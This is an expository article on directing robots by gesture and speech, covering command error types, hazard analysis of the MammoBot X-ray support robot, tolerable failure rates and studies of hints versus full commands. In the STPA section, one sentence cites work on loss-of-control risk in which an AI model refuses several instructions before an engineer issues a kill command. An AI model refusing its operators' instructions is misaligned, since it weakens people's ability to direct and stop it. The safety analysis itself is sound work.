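# Gesture and speech commands for autonomous robots, and how people keep oversight of them

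## What it means to direct a robot by gesture and speech

Gesture and speech control lets a person operate a robot by talking, pointing, looking or making hand signals, which software interprets to work out what the robot should do. It belongs to human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots work together. The robots in this field are increasingly autonomous, meaning that the person indicates a goal and the robot plans and carries out the movements itself.

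In a typical exchange, someone says "bring me that" and points loosely toward a shelf with several bottles. A friend would probably fetch the right one. *IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this kind of request. In its example, a rough point and a glance are enough to get a can of cola delivered. The request passes through a chain of separate programs before the robot delivers anything, and each program can go wrong.

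### From a phrase and a point to a moving arm

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) describes a complete system for handling spoken and pointing commands. Whisper, a speech recogniser, turns the spoken sentence into text. A camera records the person in colour and depth, and a hand tracker marks the joints of the index finger. The software accepts a pointing gesture only if the finger is fairly straight and the fingertip stays nearly still for three observations in a row, which screens out a hand that is only passing by.

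The sentence and the picture then go to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The VLM lists the objects the sentence could describe and gives each a confidence score. A separate calculation scores how well each object's position fits the direction of the finger, allowing for people's errors in judging direction and distance. The program multiplies the two scores for each object and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Roboticists call the result a belief, meaning the probabilities a robot assigns to the possible readings of a signal. In one demonstration, with several bottles in view and noisy tracking, the belief was 0.54 for one bottle and 0.41 for another, so the robot asked a question. Once it had the answer, a planner chose where to park the wheeled base, how to grip the bottle and how to move the arm without hitting anything, and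 the robot carried out the plan.

Other robots merge some of these stages. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, and most VLAs take instructions only as text. *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds gestures by marking them on the camera image. The software traces the hand's skeleton onto the image and extends a line from the fingertip across the scene. A VLM adds a written description of the gesture, such as pointing or holding out an open palm to receive something, and the VLA uses both the marked image and the text.

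Commercial designs tend to separate conversation and planning from motor control. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's current arrangement, in which a vision-language model (VLM) talks with people and plans the steps while a vision-language-action model (VLA) handles motor control. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without a VLA, in which a VLM selects from ready-made skills such as walking to a spot or opening a drawer. The system's humanoid handled the request "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" although the medicine was out of sight, because the system had stored images of the room.

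The design affects whether the person giving orders can check the robot's interpretation before it moves. MIGU first produces a list of candidates with numbers attached, which a screen or a voice could report. A VLA that goes straight from pixels to motion need not produce such a list, so the person may not find out what it took "that" to mean until they see which way the arm moves.

### Explicit and implicit commands

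An explicit command states the action, the object and the place in full. In the first IntenBot study, which put participants in a virtual home, the model sentence was "Please bring me the wine in the living room." An implicit command, or hint, leaves out at least one needed detail, which the robot must infer from gesture, gaze or context. "Bring me that", with a finger toward the wine, is implicit. (Which of the two serves people better is a question for experiments, and the answer depends on the task.)

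Pointing gestures and words like "that", "this" and "there" are deictic, meaning that what they refer to depends on the situation in which someone uses them. The object or place the person means is the referent, and grounding means linking a phrase or gesture to its referent in the scene. Sometimes the referent is not the object the person points at. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "put the tea next to this on the tray", where the person indicates one bottle and wants the robot to pick up its neighbour. A robot that always grabbed the indicated object would pick up the wrong bottle. The paper distinguishes three roles for an indicated object: the thing to move, the place to put it, and the landmark that helps to find something else.

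A command is implicit to the extent that the receiver has to fill in what is meant, whether it is given by speech, gesture or gaze. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, in *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, call it an oversimplification to treat speech as the explicit channel and gesture or gaze as the implicit one, and they use the linguistic notion of implicature to explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* (2005) defines an implicature as something meant, implied or suggested that is "distinct from what is said". For example, "I'm cold" contains no instruction, so the listener has to work out that the speaker would like the window closed. A gesture can leave almost nothing to infer, as when a signaller on a building site gives a crane driver the standard hand sign for "lower", since both have learned the code and the load is already on the hook.

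People easily slip into indirect requests when they talk to robots. Zhang and colleagues had 36 participants assemble, sort and polish things with a robot, and recorded phrases such as "And the last one." Participants said afterwards that they often made such requests without consciously intending to. One experimenter operated the robot's speech and another moved its arm from behind a one-way mirror, so the study provides evidence about how people talk to robots but didn't test how well a machine would understand them.

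### How much a short command carries

We can use information theory to measure how much information a hint leaves out. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and picking one of N equally likely goals takes log₂ N bits, so a choice among 8 goals takes 3 bits. The virtual home in the IntenBot study had seven rooms and 95 objects. If all the objects are equally likely, picking one takes about 6.6 bits. If the person also wants the object moved to a particular room, choosing among seven equally likely rooms adds about 2.8 bits.

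The words "bring me that" supply almost none of the 6.6 bits needed to pick one object out of 95, but the pointing finger supplies some. Liu and colleagues searched for the tolerance that best matched how casually people point, and chose to count every object within 11 degrees of the finger's direction as a candidate (14 degrees for gaze). At a distance of three metres, the 11-degree tolerance covers a circle about 1.2 metres across. If six objects lie inside it, the gesture has cut 95 possibilities to six, which supplies 4 bits and leaves 2.6 missing.

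If the robot acts at this point, the system itself supplies the missing bits, whether from patterns in its training data, a default that a programmer chose, or chance. Lu and colleagues report a case where this worked well. A robot was holding a cup, and the user indicated where to put it. The pointing direction alone placed much of the probability on the floor and on places near a bin. The VLM's general knowledge favoured a table, and the combined belief settled on the table to the left, which was what the user wanted. Had the user wanted the cup by the bin because it was rubbish, the same general knowledge would have led the robot away from the right spot. Yanagida and colleagues cite earlier work on a cruder version of the problem, in which VLAs choose their targets more by visual habits from training than by the words of the instruction.

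Real options are seldom equally likely. A robot with a record of someone drinking cola every afternoon needs fewer bits from that person at four o'clock. But the record is also one of the system's assumptions, and on a day when the person wants water, it biases the robot toward the wrong drink. The arithmetic is useful mainly for separating the person's part of a decision from the machine's.

It also indicates how much the robot needs to ask. In the bottle case, MIGU dropped the unlikely candidates and rescaled the remaining two from 0.54 and 0.41 to about 0.57 and 0.43. That left 0.99 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit, so a single well-chosen question was enough to settle the matter. In IntenBot, a language model instead proposes nine possible instructions, ranked by likelihood, and the person picks one in the headset, which supplies up to 3.2 bits. The list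 takes about 15 seconds to appear.

### "Put-That-There"

The idea of completing a spoken command by pointing is older than the robots that now depend on it. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a "Media Room" about sixteen feet by eleven. The user sat in an armchair facing a wall-sized screen, wearing a head-mounted microphone and a small plastic cube on a watchband. Coils in the cube picked up a magnetic field from a larger cube beside the chair, and a computer used the signal to work out the wrist's position and orientation. The speech recogniser had a vocabulary of 120 words and accepted at most five per sentence. A white cross on the screen showed where the arm was pointing.

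With this equipment the user could create coloured circles, squares and diamonds and move them. When the user said "Create a blue square there", the program read the position of the cross when the word "there" arrived. Bolt calls the word a "voice button", and the user could pause for some time before saying it.

"Put that there" went further by letting the user point to both the object and its destination. A user who can only speak has to name the object and describe the destination relative to something nearby, as in "to the right of the green square", which doesn't work on an empty stretch of screen. Pointing replaces the name and the description, and the user need not even know what the object is. The program still filled in details that the user left out. It made a square medium-sized if the user gave no size, and a programmer had decided in advance how far away "to the right of" would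 place an object.

The cross also let users see where the system had registered their pointing before they spoke a command. IntenBot shows no such marker, partly to avoid obstructing what users are looking at. Users instead check its interpretation in the list of proposals.

The follow-up paper, *The Intelligent Voice-Interactive Interface* (Schmandt and Hulteen, 1981), moved the system to ships on a map of the Caribbean. It assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate, so the program had several ways to recover from errors. If it recognised only "move", it checked whether the user was pointing at anything. It also compared the command with its list of ships. If it recognised only "blue oil tanker" and the map had none, it assumed that the user wanted to create one; if the map already had one, it asked "what command?" If two ships fitted the description, it asked "which one".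 It also outlined the ship it had chosen so that the user could abort if it was the wrong one.

Speech recognition has improved enormously since Schmandt and Hulteen's work, but their premise still holds. In the first IntenBot study, with twelve participants who were not native speakers of English, the system got about 74 percent of commands right on the raw transcripts, and 73 percent of the errors came from wrongly transcribed pronunciation. Schmandt and Hulteen's program could reverse a mistake by putting a ship back where it had been, but a robot that has poured the wrong liquid into a pan cannot undo it.

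### Three ways a command fails

Speech engineers sort recognition errors into classes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Using Speech Recognition* (2008), a textbook chapter, lists insertion, where the recogniser registers a noise such as a door slam or a breath as a word; rejection, where it fails to register a spoken word; and substitution, where it registers the wrong word. These classes carry over to whole commands given to robots, whether by speech or gesture.

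A false activation occurs when the robot acts on speech or movement that was not a command. For example, someone might say "just throw it out" on the telephone, and the robot bins the letter on the table.

A missed command is one the robot does not register. For example, a cook calls "wait" over a running tap, and the robot keeps clearing the worktop.

A misreading occurs when the robot registers a command but interprets it incorrectly. For example, a person says "bring me that" while pointing at a mug behind a glass, and the robot picks up the glass. This can happen even when the robot transcribes the words perfectly, because "that" could refer to either object.

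The chapter warns against combining these errors into a single accuracy figure, since each may affect an application differently. This matters more when the application is a robot with arms. Missing five requests in a hundred would make the robot a nuisance, but five false activations in a hundred while it holds a knife would be a reason to stop using it.

How much people can do about such errors depends on oversight, meaning their ability to see what the system took them to mean, to correct it and to stop it. The outline around the ship was an early form of oversight. Part of this idea is now law in the European Union. Its 2023 machinery regulation, in a clause reproduced in Certifico's *1.1.6*, requires manufacturers to adapt an autonomous machine, where relevant, to respond to people suitably, for instance with words or gestures. The machine must also, where relevant, communicate its planned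 actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why".

A person's chance to step in differs among the three failures. If the robot announces its choice and leaves time for a reply, the person can catch a misreading before the robot moves. A false activation starts without a command, perhaps when nobody is watching. The only sign of a missed command is that the robot's behavior doesn't change, and the usual remedy is to repeat the command. That is fine when asking for a can of cola, but if the missed command was "stop", the arm keeps moving until the robot recognizes the repeated command.

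## Finding the commands whose misreading would do harm

Before building a robot, designers need to know which commands would be dangerous for it to miss or misread, because this affects which sensors, buttons and checks the robot needs. They can find out through hazard analysis. A team works through a description of the planned system, writes down what could go wrong at each step and what harm would follow, and then changes the design.

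*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, where recent work emphasises avoiding collisions and coping with falls and hardware failures. Collision avoidance doesn't prevent harm when a robot misreads a command and brings someone the wrong pills.

### Guide words

One family of methods began in the chemical industry. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, engineers combine a quantity such as temperature or flow with a guide word such as "more" or "reverse", then ask what could cause that deviation and what effects it would have. A variant for computer systems, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues adapt these to robots in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography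 Support* (2026). Omission means the robot fails to act when required, and commission means it acts without a valid trigger. Value covers wrong data, wrong movements and excessive force.

When applied to commands, "omission" means a missed command, "commission" a false activation, and "value" a misreading. "Early" and "late" cover cases where the robot understands the command correctly but does harm by acting at the wrong time.

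Suppose a robot is holding a mug of hot tea and a person holds out an open palm to take it. If the robot misses the gesture (omission), the person tugs at the mug and spills the tea. If someone opens a hand while telling a story and the robot mistakes this for the gesture (commission), it drops the mug. It may let go before the person's fingers have closed around the handle (early), or hold on until the person is already pulling (late). Or it may take the palm to mean "put it here" and set the hot mug down on bare skin (value).

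Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, applies a longer list of guide words to diagrams of the messages that pass between people and a robot, including gestures and voice signals. The list includes messages sent to the wrong receiver, messages in reverse order and messages with some parameters missing. Guiochet treats a message with missing parameters as a deviation to investigate, but a robot built to accept hints receives such messages routinely. Its designers therefore have to ask, for every detail the robot fills in, what would happen if it got that detail wrong.

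The work is tedious, but it took less than half a month of one person's time for each of the three robot projects in Guiochet's paper. For a mobile factory robot with an arm, the analyst considered 1,397 possible deviations in 91 messages, found 589 meaningful and wrote safety recommendations for 274. This analysis and a separate check of each task's conditions produced a list of 21 hazards. The results seem to depend on the analyst. On a later, similar factory robot, a different person considered 2,196 deviations and found only 87 meaningful, though that study ended with more hazards (28). Guiochet also warns that no single technique finds every hazard.

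### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the actions that control a system and asks in which circumstances each would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it leads to a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
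- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

The last applies only to actions with a duration. When a person beckons a robot closer, for example, the robot has to stop approaching once the hand stops moving.

Analysts write each unsafe action in a fixed form that names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. For the tea, they might write "the robot releases its grip while the person's hand is not carrying the mug's weight" and link it to the hazard of scalding. The context has to describe the true situation, so "when the robot wrongly believes the person has hold of the mug" would be a mistake. A wrong belief is one possible cause of the unsafe action, and analysts look for causes in a later step of STPA.

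Reversing the sentence gives a design rule that the robot must not release its grip until the person's hand is carrying the weight. A force sensor in the robot's wrist can check this. The rule protects the person however badly the software misreads the gesture.

Leveson and Thomas treat people as controllers too, so the analysis includes someone who doesn't say "stop" when they should. The method also works for AI systems without bodies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to an engineer's chat commands and "kill" command, including the case where the engineer gives the kill command only after the model has refused several instructions.

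STPA assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, a Navy pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software substituted a live missile in a better position. Nothing had broken, and the software had followed its rule for choosing a missile, but apparently nobody knew that it could do this. A robot that fills in what a hint leaves out also follows such rules, and the person giving the hint may not know them either.

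Language models can draft these lists. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), human reviewers judged 39 of 50 generated unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. Current models would probably score higher. But the score doesn't account for unsafe control actions the model missed, and reviewers can remove a bad entry more easily than they can notice a missing one.

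A model can also check each command for hazards as it arrives. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which gives a language model the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do. Before the robot plans anything, the model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user's condition. This could catch a request that is harmless from most adults but dangerous from a small child. It is weaker against misreadings, because the model checks only the command it receives, and a misread command can look safe.

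### MammoBot, a robot that holds patients in position

Stefanakos and colleagues used both methods on MammoBot, a prototype that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Patients must hold strenuous positions steadily, and staff can't hold them in place because of the radiation. Two robot arms support them instead, with force sensors at the wrists and a thermal camera that tracks posture without taking recognisable pictures. Most patients would use the robot only once every three years, so they would have little chance to get used to it.

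The team worked out the procedure with radiographers, roboticists and people with lived experience of impaired mobility. The system starts up and checks itself, identifies the next X-ray view, detects the patient's posture and plans a path for the arms. It then moves the arms, makes fine adjustments, holds still while the radiographer takes the image, and releases the patient. The radiographer can give commands by voice or by hand.

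The procedure moves to the next step only when conditions such as a valid posture and the radiographer's approval are met. Either the patient or the radiographer can trigger a protective stop by saying "stop" or through the operator controls, and the robot can then resume under supervision. A separate hardware emergency stop disables the motors.

The team then applied the five guide words to each step and decision, and rated every resulting entry from "annoyance" to "high". One entry rated "high" is arm motion that nobody authorised. A spurious command, an outdated motion plan or a mistaken click could cause it, and the arms could startle or strike the patient. The proposed remedies are explicit confirmation before any movement, limits on speed and force, and protective zones.

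The entries on stopping are more worrying because stopping the robot is the person's main way of correcting everything else. The speech recogniser may miss "stop", the software may process it too slowly, or the command may reach only some of the motors. In each case the arms keep moving against someone who has asked them to stop, and the team rates all three as high. It recommends several independent ways to stop the robot, by voice, on screen and with a manual control. At least one of them should work without the user interface and be safety-rated, meaning that engineers have built and assessed it to a standard that limits how often it may fail. Stop requests should travel on a high-priority channel with a guaranteed response time, and a sound or light should confirm that the robot has registered them.

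The team rates the harm from an unnecessary stop as low. To prevent such stops, it suggests filtering out uncertain detections of the keyword and using a guarded or press-and-hold button. Both measures would make a real stop harder to give. A strict filter will reject some frightened or breathless voices, and a patient with weak arms may not manage to hold down a button, though the same analysis elsewhere recommends a low-effort stop signal for patients. The team's ratings imply that the design should accept many unnecessary stops to avoid missing one real one.

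The table also shows that acting too early is generally more serious than acting too late. Of the 12 entries for acting too early, the team rates seven as high, including moving before the patient is ready and releasing a patient who isn't yet stable. Of the 14 entries for acting too late, ten are only annoyances and two are rated high, which are detecting a fault too late and processing a stop too late. For this robot, waiting usually does little harm unless someone wants it to stop. This is relevant to whether a robot should ask before it acts.

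Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards come from mistimed actions and from people misunderstanding the system's state, with no broken component involved. For example, a radiographer may accept a posture before the patient has settled, or a patient may move away before the arms have returned to rest. This result is partly because the team applied STPA only to the actions of radiographers and patients, and used the guide words for technical faults. But Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021), which applied the same two methods to a robot that waits for spoken confirmation before helping someone into a jacket. They recorded 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors, and the types they highlighted included badly timed joint actions and users acting on unclear information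 from the robot.

MammoBot's revised requirements reduce the reliance on perfect timing. No single user action can start a movement, an X-ray or a release. The system waits a minimum time after a change of posture, and after an interruption it rechecks the posture, the motion plan and the patient's readiness. It must also show when a decision is still provisional and who is responsible for moving to the next step. These requirements come from a modelled procedure and expert judgment, and the team still has to test them with users.

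Stopping can be dangerous when a robot is holding a person. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues note that an emergency stop could hurt someone the robot is dressing or helping to balance. MammoBot is required to take a low-force, low-rigidity posture after an interruption, but its team also gives a high rating to the hazard of removing support while the patient still relies on it. The designers will have to specify what "stop" does when a patient is leaning on the robot's arms.

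### How rare each failure must be

Designers can't work out how reliable a robot has to be from a severity rating alone, because that also depends on how often people use the command. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day.

Engineers who design machine controls already combine severity with exposure. According to IFA (2017), the German social accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, they usually ask whether the injury would normally be reversible, how often or how long people are exposed to the danger, and whether people could avoid it. The answers determine which of five performance levels is required.

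A first estimate of the highest tolerable failure rate for a command is the number of harmful failures acceptable per year divided by the number of times people give the command per year. The table below assumes that the acceptable limits are a nuisance once a week, a loss of property once a year, a reversible injury once in ten years and an irreversible injury once in a thousand years. These limits and the frequencies of use are illustrative, and a care home or a regulator might choose others.

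| Command | What goes wrong | Severity and reversibility | Use | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that", pointing at drinks | Wrong drink | Nuisance; the robot can swap it | 10 a day | 1 in 70 |
| "Throw that out" | Wrong letter goes in the bin | Loss; reversible until someone empties the bin | 1 a day | 1 in 365 |
| Open palm, asking for hot tea | Robot lets go too early | Burn that normally heals | 3 a day | 1 in 11,000 |
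| "Stop" | Arm keeps moving | Crushed hand; irreversible | 1 a month | 1 in 12,000 |
| "Bring me that", pointing at medicines | Wrong pills | Poisoning; possibly irreversible | 2 a day | 1 in 730,000 |
| Workshop hand sign for "raise it" | Robot lowers the load | Crushed hand; irreversible | 50 per working day | 1 in 12.5 million |

"Bring me that" appears twice in the table, with tolerable rates that differ by a factor of about 10,000. A single accuracy figure for the phrase would be useless, and the robot needs stricter checks when the person points toward the medicine cabinet. False activations don't fit in the table because there is no command to count, so it makes more sense to set a maximum number per hour of operation.

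Once in a thousand years is a reasonable limit because it applies to each robot separately. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that manufacturers will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026. If each had one command that caused an irreversible injury once in a thousand years, there would be about 82 such injuries a year.

The calculation assumes that every failure does harm. If the person reads the label and catches 99 out of 100 wrong bottles, the tolerable rate for medicines rises to 1 in 7,300. Leveson and Thomas would still list the wrong bottle as a hazard, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard doesn't work. IFA does let engineers count protection that works independently of the control system when they set the required level. Designers can follow both by keeping the hazard on the list and relaxing the rate only for safeguards they have good reason to trust.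 When a care-home resident asks for a bath that is "nice and toasty", as in Rachman and colleagues' scenario, a valve that limits the water temperature prevents scalding however the robot interprets "toasty", and it is much more dependable than a tired resident reading a small label.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a developer tests a command n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. This rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and gave it for n above 30.

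A developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 commands. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 4,700 trials in total.

Small studies support much weaker claims. After 24 clean trials the true failure rate could still be about 12 percent, after 30 about 10 percent, and after 100 about 3 percent. These percentages are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. Establishing the 1 in 70 required in the table for fetching drinks would take about 210 clean trials. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic, and more so when analysts combine several such bounds.

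Testing alone is impractical for the commands at the bottom of the table. Showing a rate below 1 in 730,000 would take about 2.2 million error-free trials, or more than four years of nonstop testing at one a minute. For these commands, developers have to rely mainly on safeguards that work even when the robot misunderstands, such as a locked medicine cabinet or the rule about the weight of the mug. They can test each safeguard separately.

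The textbook *Statistics for Business* explains that the 3/n rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Robot studies easily break this condition, because repeated commands from one person are all affected by that person's accent, pointing habits or tremor, so they are not independent. If the first IntenBot study had recruited twelve native speakers of English, for example, it might have missed the pronunciation problem however many commands each of them gave.

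Suppose 12 people give 250 commands each and the robot makes no mistakes in the 3,000 trials. If the robot fails for a certain kind of speaker, we can only be 95 percent confident that such speakers make up less than about 22 percent of the population from which the participants came, because only 12 people were tested. If the participants are all young engineers from one laboratory, the results are little evidence of how well the robot would understand anyone else.

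A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much information is lost by repeating trials with the same people. It divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar one person's trials are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the 3,000 trials from 12 people give about as much information as 223 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 74. If 300 people gave ten commands each, the 3,000 trials would be equivalent to about 2,070 independent ones, and the bound would be about 1 in 690.

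## Choosing between full commands and hints

Once designers know what error rate is acceptable for each command, they can decide which commands people may give as hints and which they must spell out. When researchers compared the two directly, full commands were more accurate, and hints saved no time.

### How IntenBot combines speech, gaze and pointing

The comparison used IntenBot, the system that Liu and colleagues built for casual requests. The user wears a ring with a small button and a headset that records speech and tracks the eyes and hands. Touching the button with the thumb starts the recording. Pressing it captures where the user is looking and where any outstretched thumb or index finger points. Lifting the thumb ends the command. To ask for two things at once, the user presses the button while indicating the first, then again while indicating the second.

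The software lists the objects near each of these directions. A language model (GPT-4o) receives the lists, the transcript, the user's position and a map of every object in the home. Because the map includes things out of sight, the model can suggest an object in another room that the user only named. Its prompt gives words priority over gaze and pointing, which helps because people are always looking at something, often something irrelevant. The headset shows the model's nine suggestions three at a time, and the robot does nothing until the user picks one. If none is right, the user can try again.

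### Fewer words but no time saved

In the first study, each of the 12 participants gave a virtual robot 54 commands, 18 by each of three methods: a full spoken command, a full spoken command that they could support by looking or pointing, and a hint. Half of the tasks involved fetching one object. The rest were longer, such as fetching two objects or moving one to another room. The target was in plain view, hidden inside something in the same room, or in a different room. During some commands, participants also had to chat with an avatar or count how often a colour word on a screen matched the colour of its letters.

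Hints took fewer words, but all three methods took about equally long. Six participants said they looked or pointed after speaking rather than during it, which would have used up the time that the shorter sentence saved. The study also made full commands easier than they would be at home, because participants read a description of each task and prepared their wording before the clock started.

Full spoken commands were significantly more accurate than hints, both overall and in the longer tasks. For fetching a single object, hints still worked more than 95 percent of the time. During conversation, the methods didn't differ significantly in accuracy, and seven participants felt comfortable slipping in a hint, whereas most waited for a pause before giving a full command. The colour-word task, by contrast, made hints harder to give because it demanded so much attention that participants struggled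 to look or point at anything else.

### What "95 percent accurate" means

Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.4 percent across all three methods, up from a raw figure of 73.6 percent. Most of the difference comes from the participants' accents. The researchers listened to the recordings, corrected the words the speech recogniser had got wrong because of pronunciation, and gave the corrected text to the language model. This correction alone raises the accuracy to about 93 percent. The researchers also stopped counting it as an error when the model split a request for two objects into two suggestions, a fault they fixed before the second study.

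Correcting the transcripts is reasonable for comparing hints with full commands. But the raw figure is more useful for deciding whether to install such a system, because about one in four of these people's commands would have failed with that speech recogniser. Newer recognisers may well do better.

The 95 percent accuracy figure is also generous, because it counts a result as correct if the right instruction appears anywhere among the nine suggestions. If six objects lie within the tolerance around a pointing finger, a list of nine can include all six without the model identifying which one the person wants. This is good enough for IntenBot, because its users choose from the list. A robot that acted on the first suggestion would make more mistakes, and the 95 percent figure does not show how many more.

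The researchers also chose the 11-degree and 14-degree tolerances because these gave the highest accuracy on the same trials, so the system would probably do slightly worse with new people. A pilot for the second study confirmed that such wide tolerances let in too many objects. The researchers then gave priority to objects within 8 degrees of the finger or 2.8 degrees of the gaze, and treated the rest as less likely targets.

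### Training people to say less

In the second study, 12 other people used the complete system, including the list of suggestions. To avoid the problem with accents, they spoke their native language, which software translated into English. They could attempt each task up to three times.

This time participants compared full spoken commands with two other modes. In the free mode, they could combine speech, gaze and pointing however they liked. In the terse mode, after brief training, they used as few words as possible while pointing or looking. For example, they said only "Bring" for a bottle in view, or "Whiskey" for a bottle in another room. For single objects, they also tried a silent mode.

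The free mode was about as fast and accurate as full speech, and participants rated it as more efficient and less mentally demanding. The terse mode sharply cut the number of words but needed more attempts than either alternative, and tasks took longer than in the free mode. One cause was that the recogniser had less context to identify a word spoken alone. Shorter commands may therefore not help someone with a strong accent.

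Half of the participants doubted that the system could understand such short commands. One said the terse mode "made me doubt the system's accuracy", even though it usually worked. Another avoided it during conversations because they "preferred not to risk failure and repetition." With full speech, however, five participants found it unintuitive and troublesome to put everything into words.

After seeing a wrong list, participants spoke more clearly or pointed more carefully, and by the second attempt every method had passed 90 percent. They could correct themselves safely because the robot was still waiting for them to choose.

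Giving the command took about five seconds on average, and only two for a single object. The whole exchange took more than 20 seconds, mainly because the language model, GPT-4o, took about 15. We can use these figures to work out when a hint is worth its extra mistakes. Suppose a hint saves s seconds but raises the chance of having to repeat the command by d, and each repeat takes T seconds. The hint saves time on average only if s is greater than d × T. If a repeat takes 20 seconds, a hint that saves one second must cause fewer than five extra repeats per hundred commands. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a faster model that cut T to five seconds would raise that limit to 20.

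The same calculation shows why the severity of a misreading should affect the choice. If a misreading puts someone in hospital for a day, T is 86,400 seconds, so saving one second per command would justify at most one extra misreading in 86,400 commands, and few people would accept even that trade.

### Objects that are hard to describe

Pointing did save time in another experiment. Lai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Multimodal Fusion-Based Human–Robot Interaction*, built a system for older people in which the user says an action, a type of object and a word such as "this" while pointing with the forearm. A robot arm then picks up, moves or pours from the object. The 27 participants, six of them elderly, entered commands in about half the time they needed with memorised gestures, spoken descriptions or a dialogue with a VLM.

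The results differ from IntenBot's partly because the alternatives were slower. IntenBot's participants had a prepared sentence and an object with a short name, such as "wine". Participants in the other experiment had to distinguish between two cups and two bowls, recall gestures from a chart, or answer the VLM's questions. The four systems also used different software, so pointing itself may account for only part of the difference. Still, the two experiments suggest that pointing saves time mainly when an object takes long to describe.

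### Steering a blimp with partial hints

Several weak hints can add up to a clear instruction. *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a small helium blimp that people steer by pushing it or by telling it to go straight, left, right or back. Five people each completed 60 trials, 20 with only pushes, 20 with only speech and 20 with any mixture of the two. Each trial's goal was chosen at random from eight, and the trial succeeded if the blimp reached that goal after at most five pushes or spoken commands.

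Speech alone succeeded in 63 of 100 trials, and speech combined with pushes succeeded in 86 of 100. Choosing one of eight goals takes 3 bits, so one word from a set of four, which carries at most 2 bits, is not enough. A push can indicate any direction, so it carries more information, and nearly half of the successful trials with pushes alone needed only one. But when the first push was ambiguous, the person had to walk over to the blimp to push it again. All five participants settled on a push for the rough direction, followed by a word to choose among the remaining goals. They had the most trouble with goals in the middle, which had close neighbours.

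The blimp's software keeps a large set of guesses, each combining a goal with a path to it. Every push or word gives more weight to the guesses that fit, and the program always keeps a few guesses for each goal so that one misleading cue can't eliminate the right goal. In simulations, the program needed 1.88 interactions to find the right goal when it started with a strong bias toward the wrong one, compared with 1.75 when it started with no preference, so people could easily correct the bias.

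In another test, a person used hints to steer the blimp around an obstacle that its software had no data on. The person pushed the blimp toward a neighbouring goal and then said "go right", and it flew to the intended goal along a curve that would have been much harder to describe in words.

However, the blimp sets off toward its best guess after every hint. Most successful trials with the mixture took two interactions, so the blimp had presumably often started toward the wrong goal first. A wrong start is harmless for a soft balloon but not for an arm carrying hot tea. Success within five interactions, like IntenBot's list of nine, is a poor way to judge a robot that has to be right the first time. The study also had only five participants and didn't test pointing, although the software supports it.

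### Full commands can go wrong too

A full command can still be the wrong one. In *Walk Along*, Zhang, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) had 218 people at Delft University of Technology steer Spot, a four-legged robot, along a course with ten turns. Participants used only three commands (walk forward, rotate left and rotate right), which they gave by voice or hand sign while either standing at the start or walking along with the robot. Spot didn't have to fill in any missing details.

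People who stood still and used hand signs turned Spot the wrong way about once in 47 turns. Many of these mistakes happened when the robot was facing them, so its right was their left. When they walked with it and could stay behind it, the rate fell to about one in 300. Walking made no significant difference to the rate for spoken commands.

Nearly all the participants were engineering students in their twenties, and other people might confuse left and right more often. The workshop hand sign in the earlier severity table must fail no more than once in 12.5 million uses. If people made mistakes at rates close to those in Delft, these mistakes alone would make the sign unacceptable unless an independent safeguard prevented injury.

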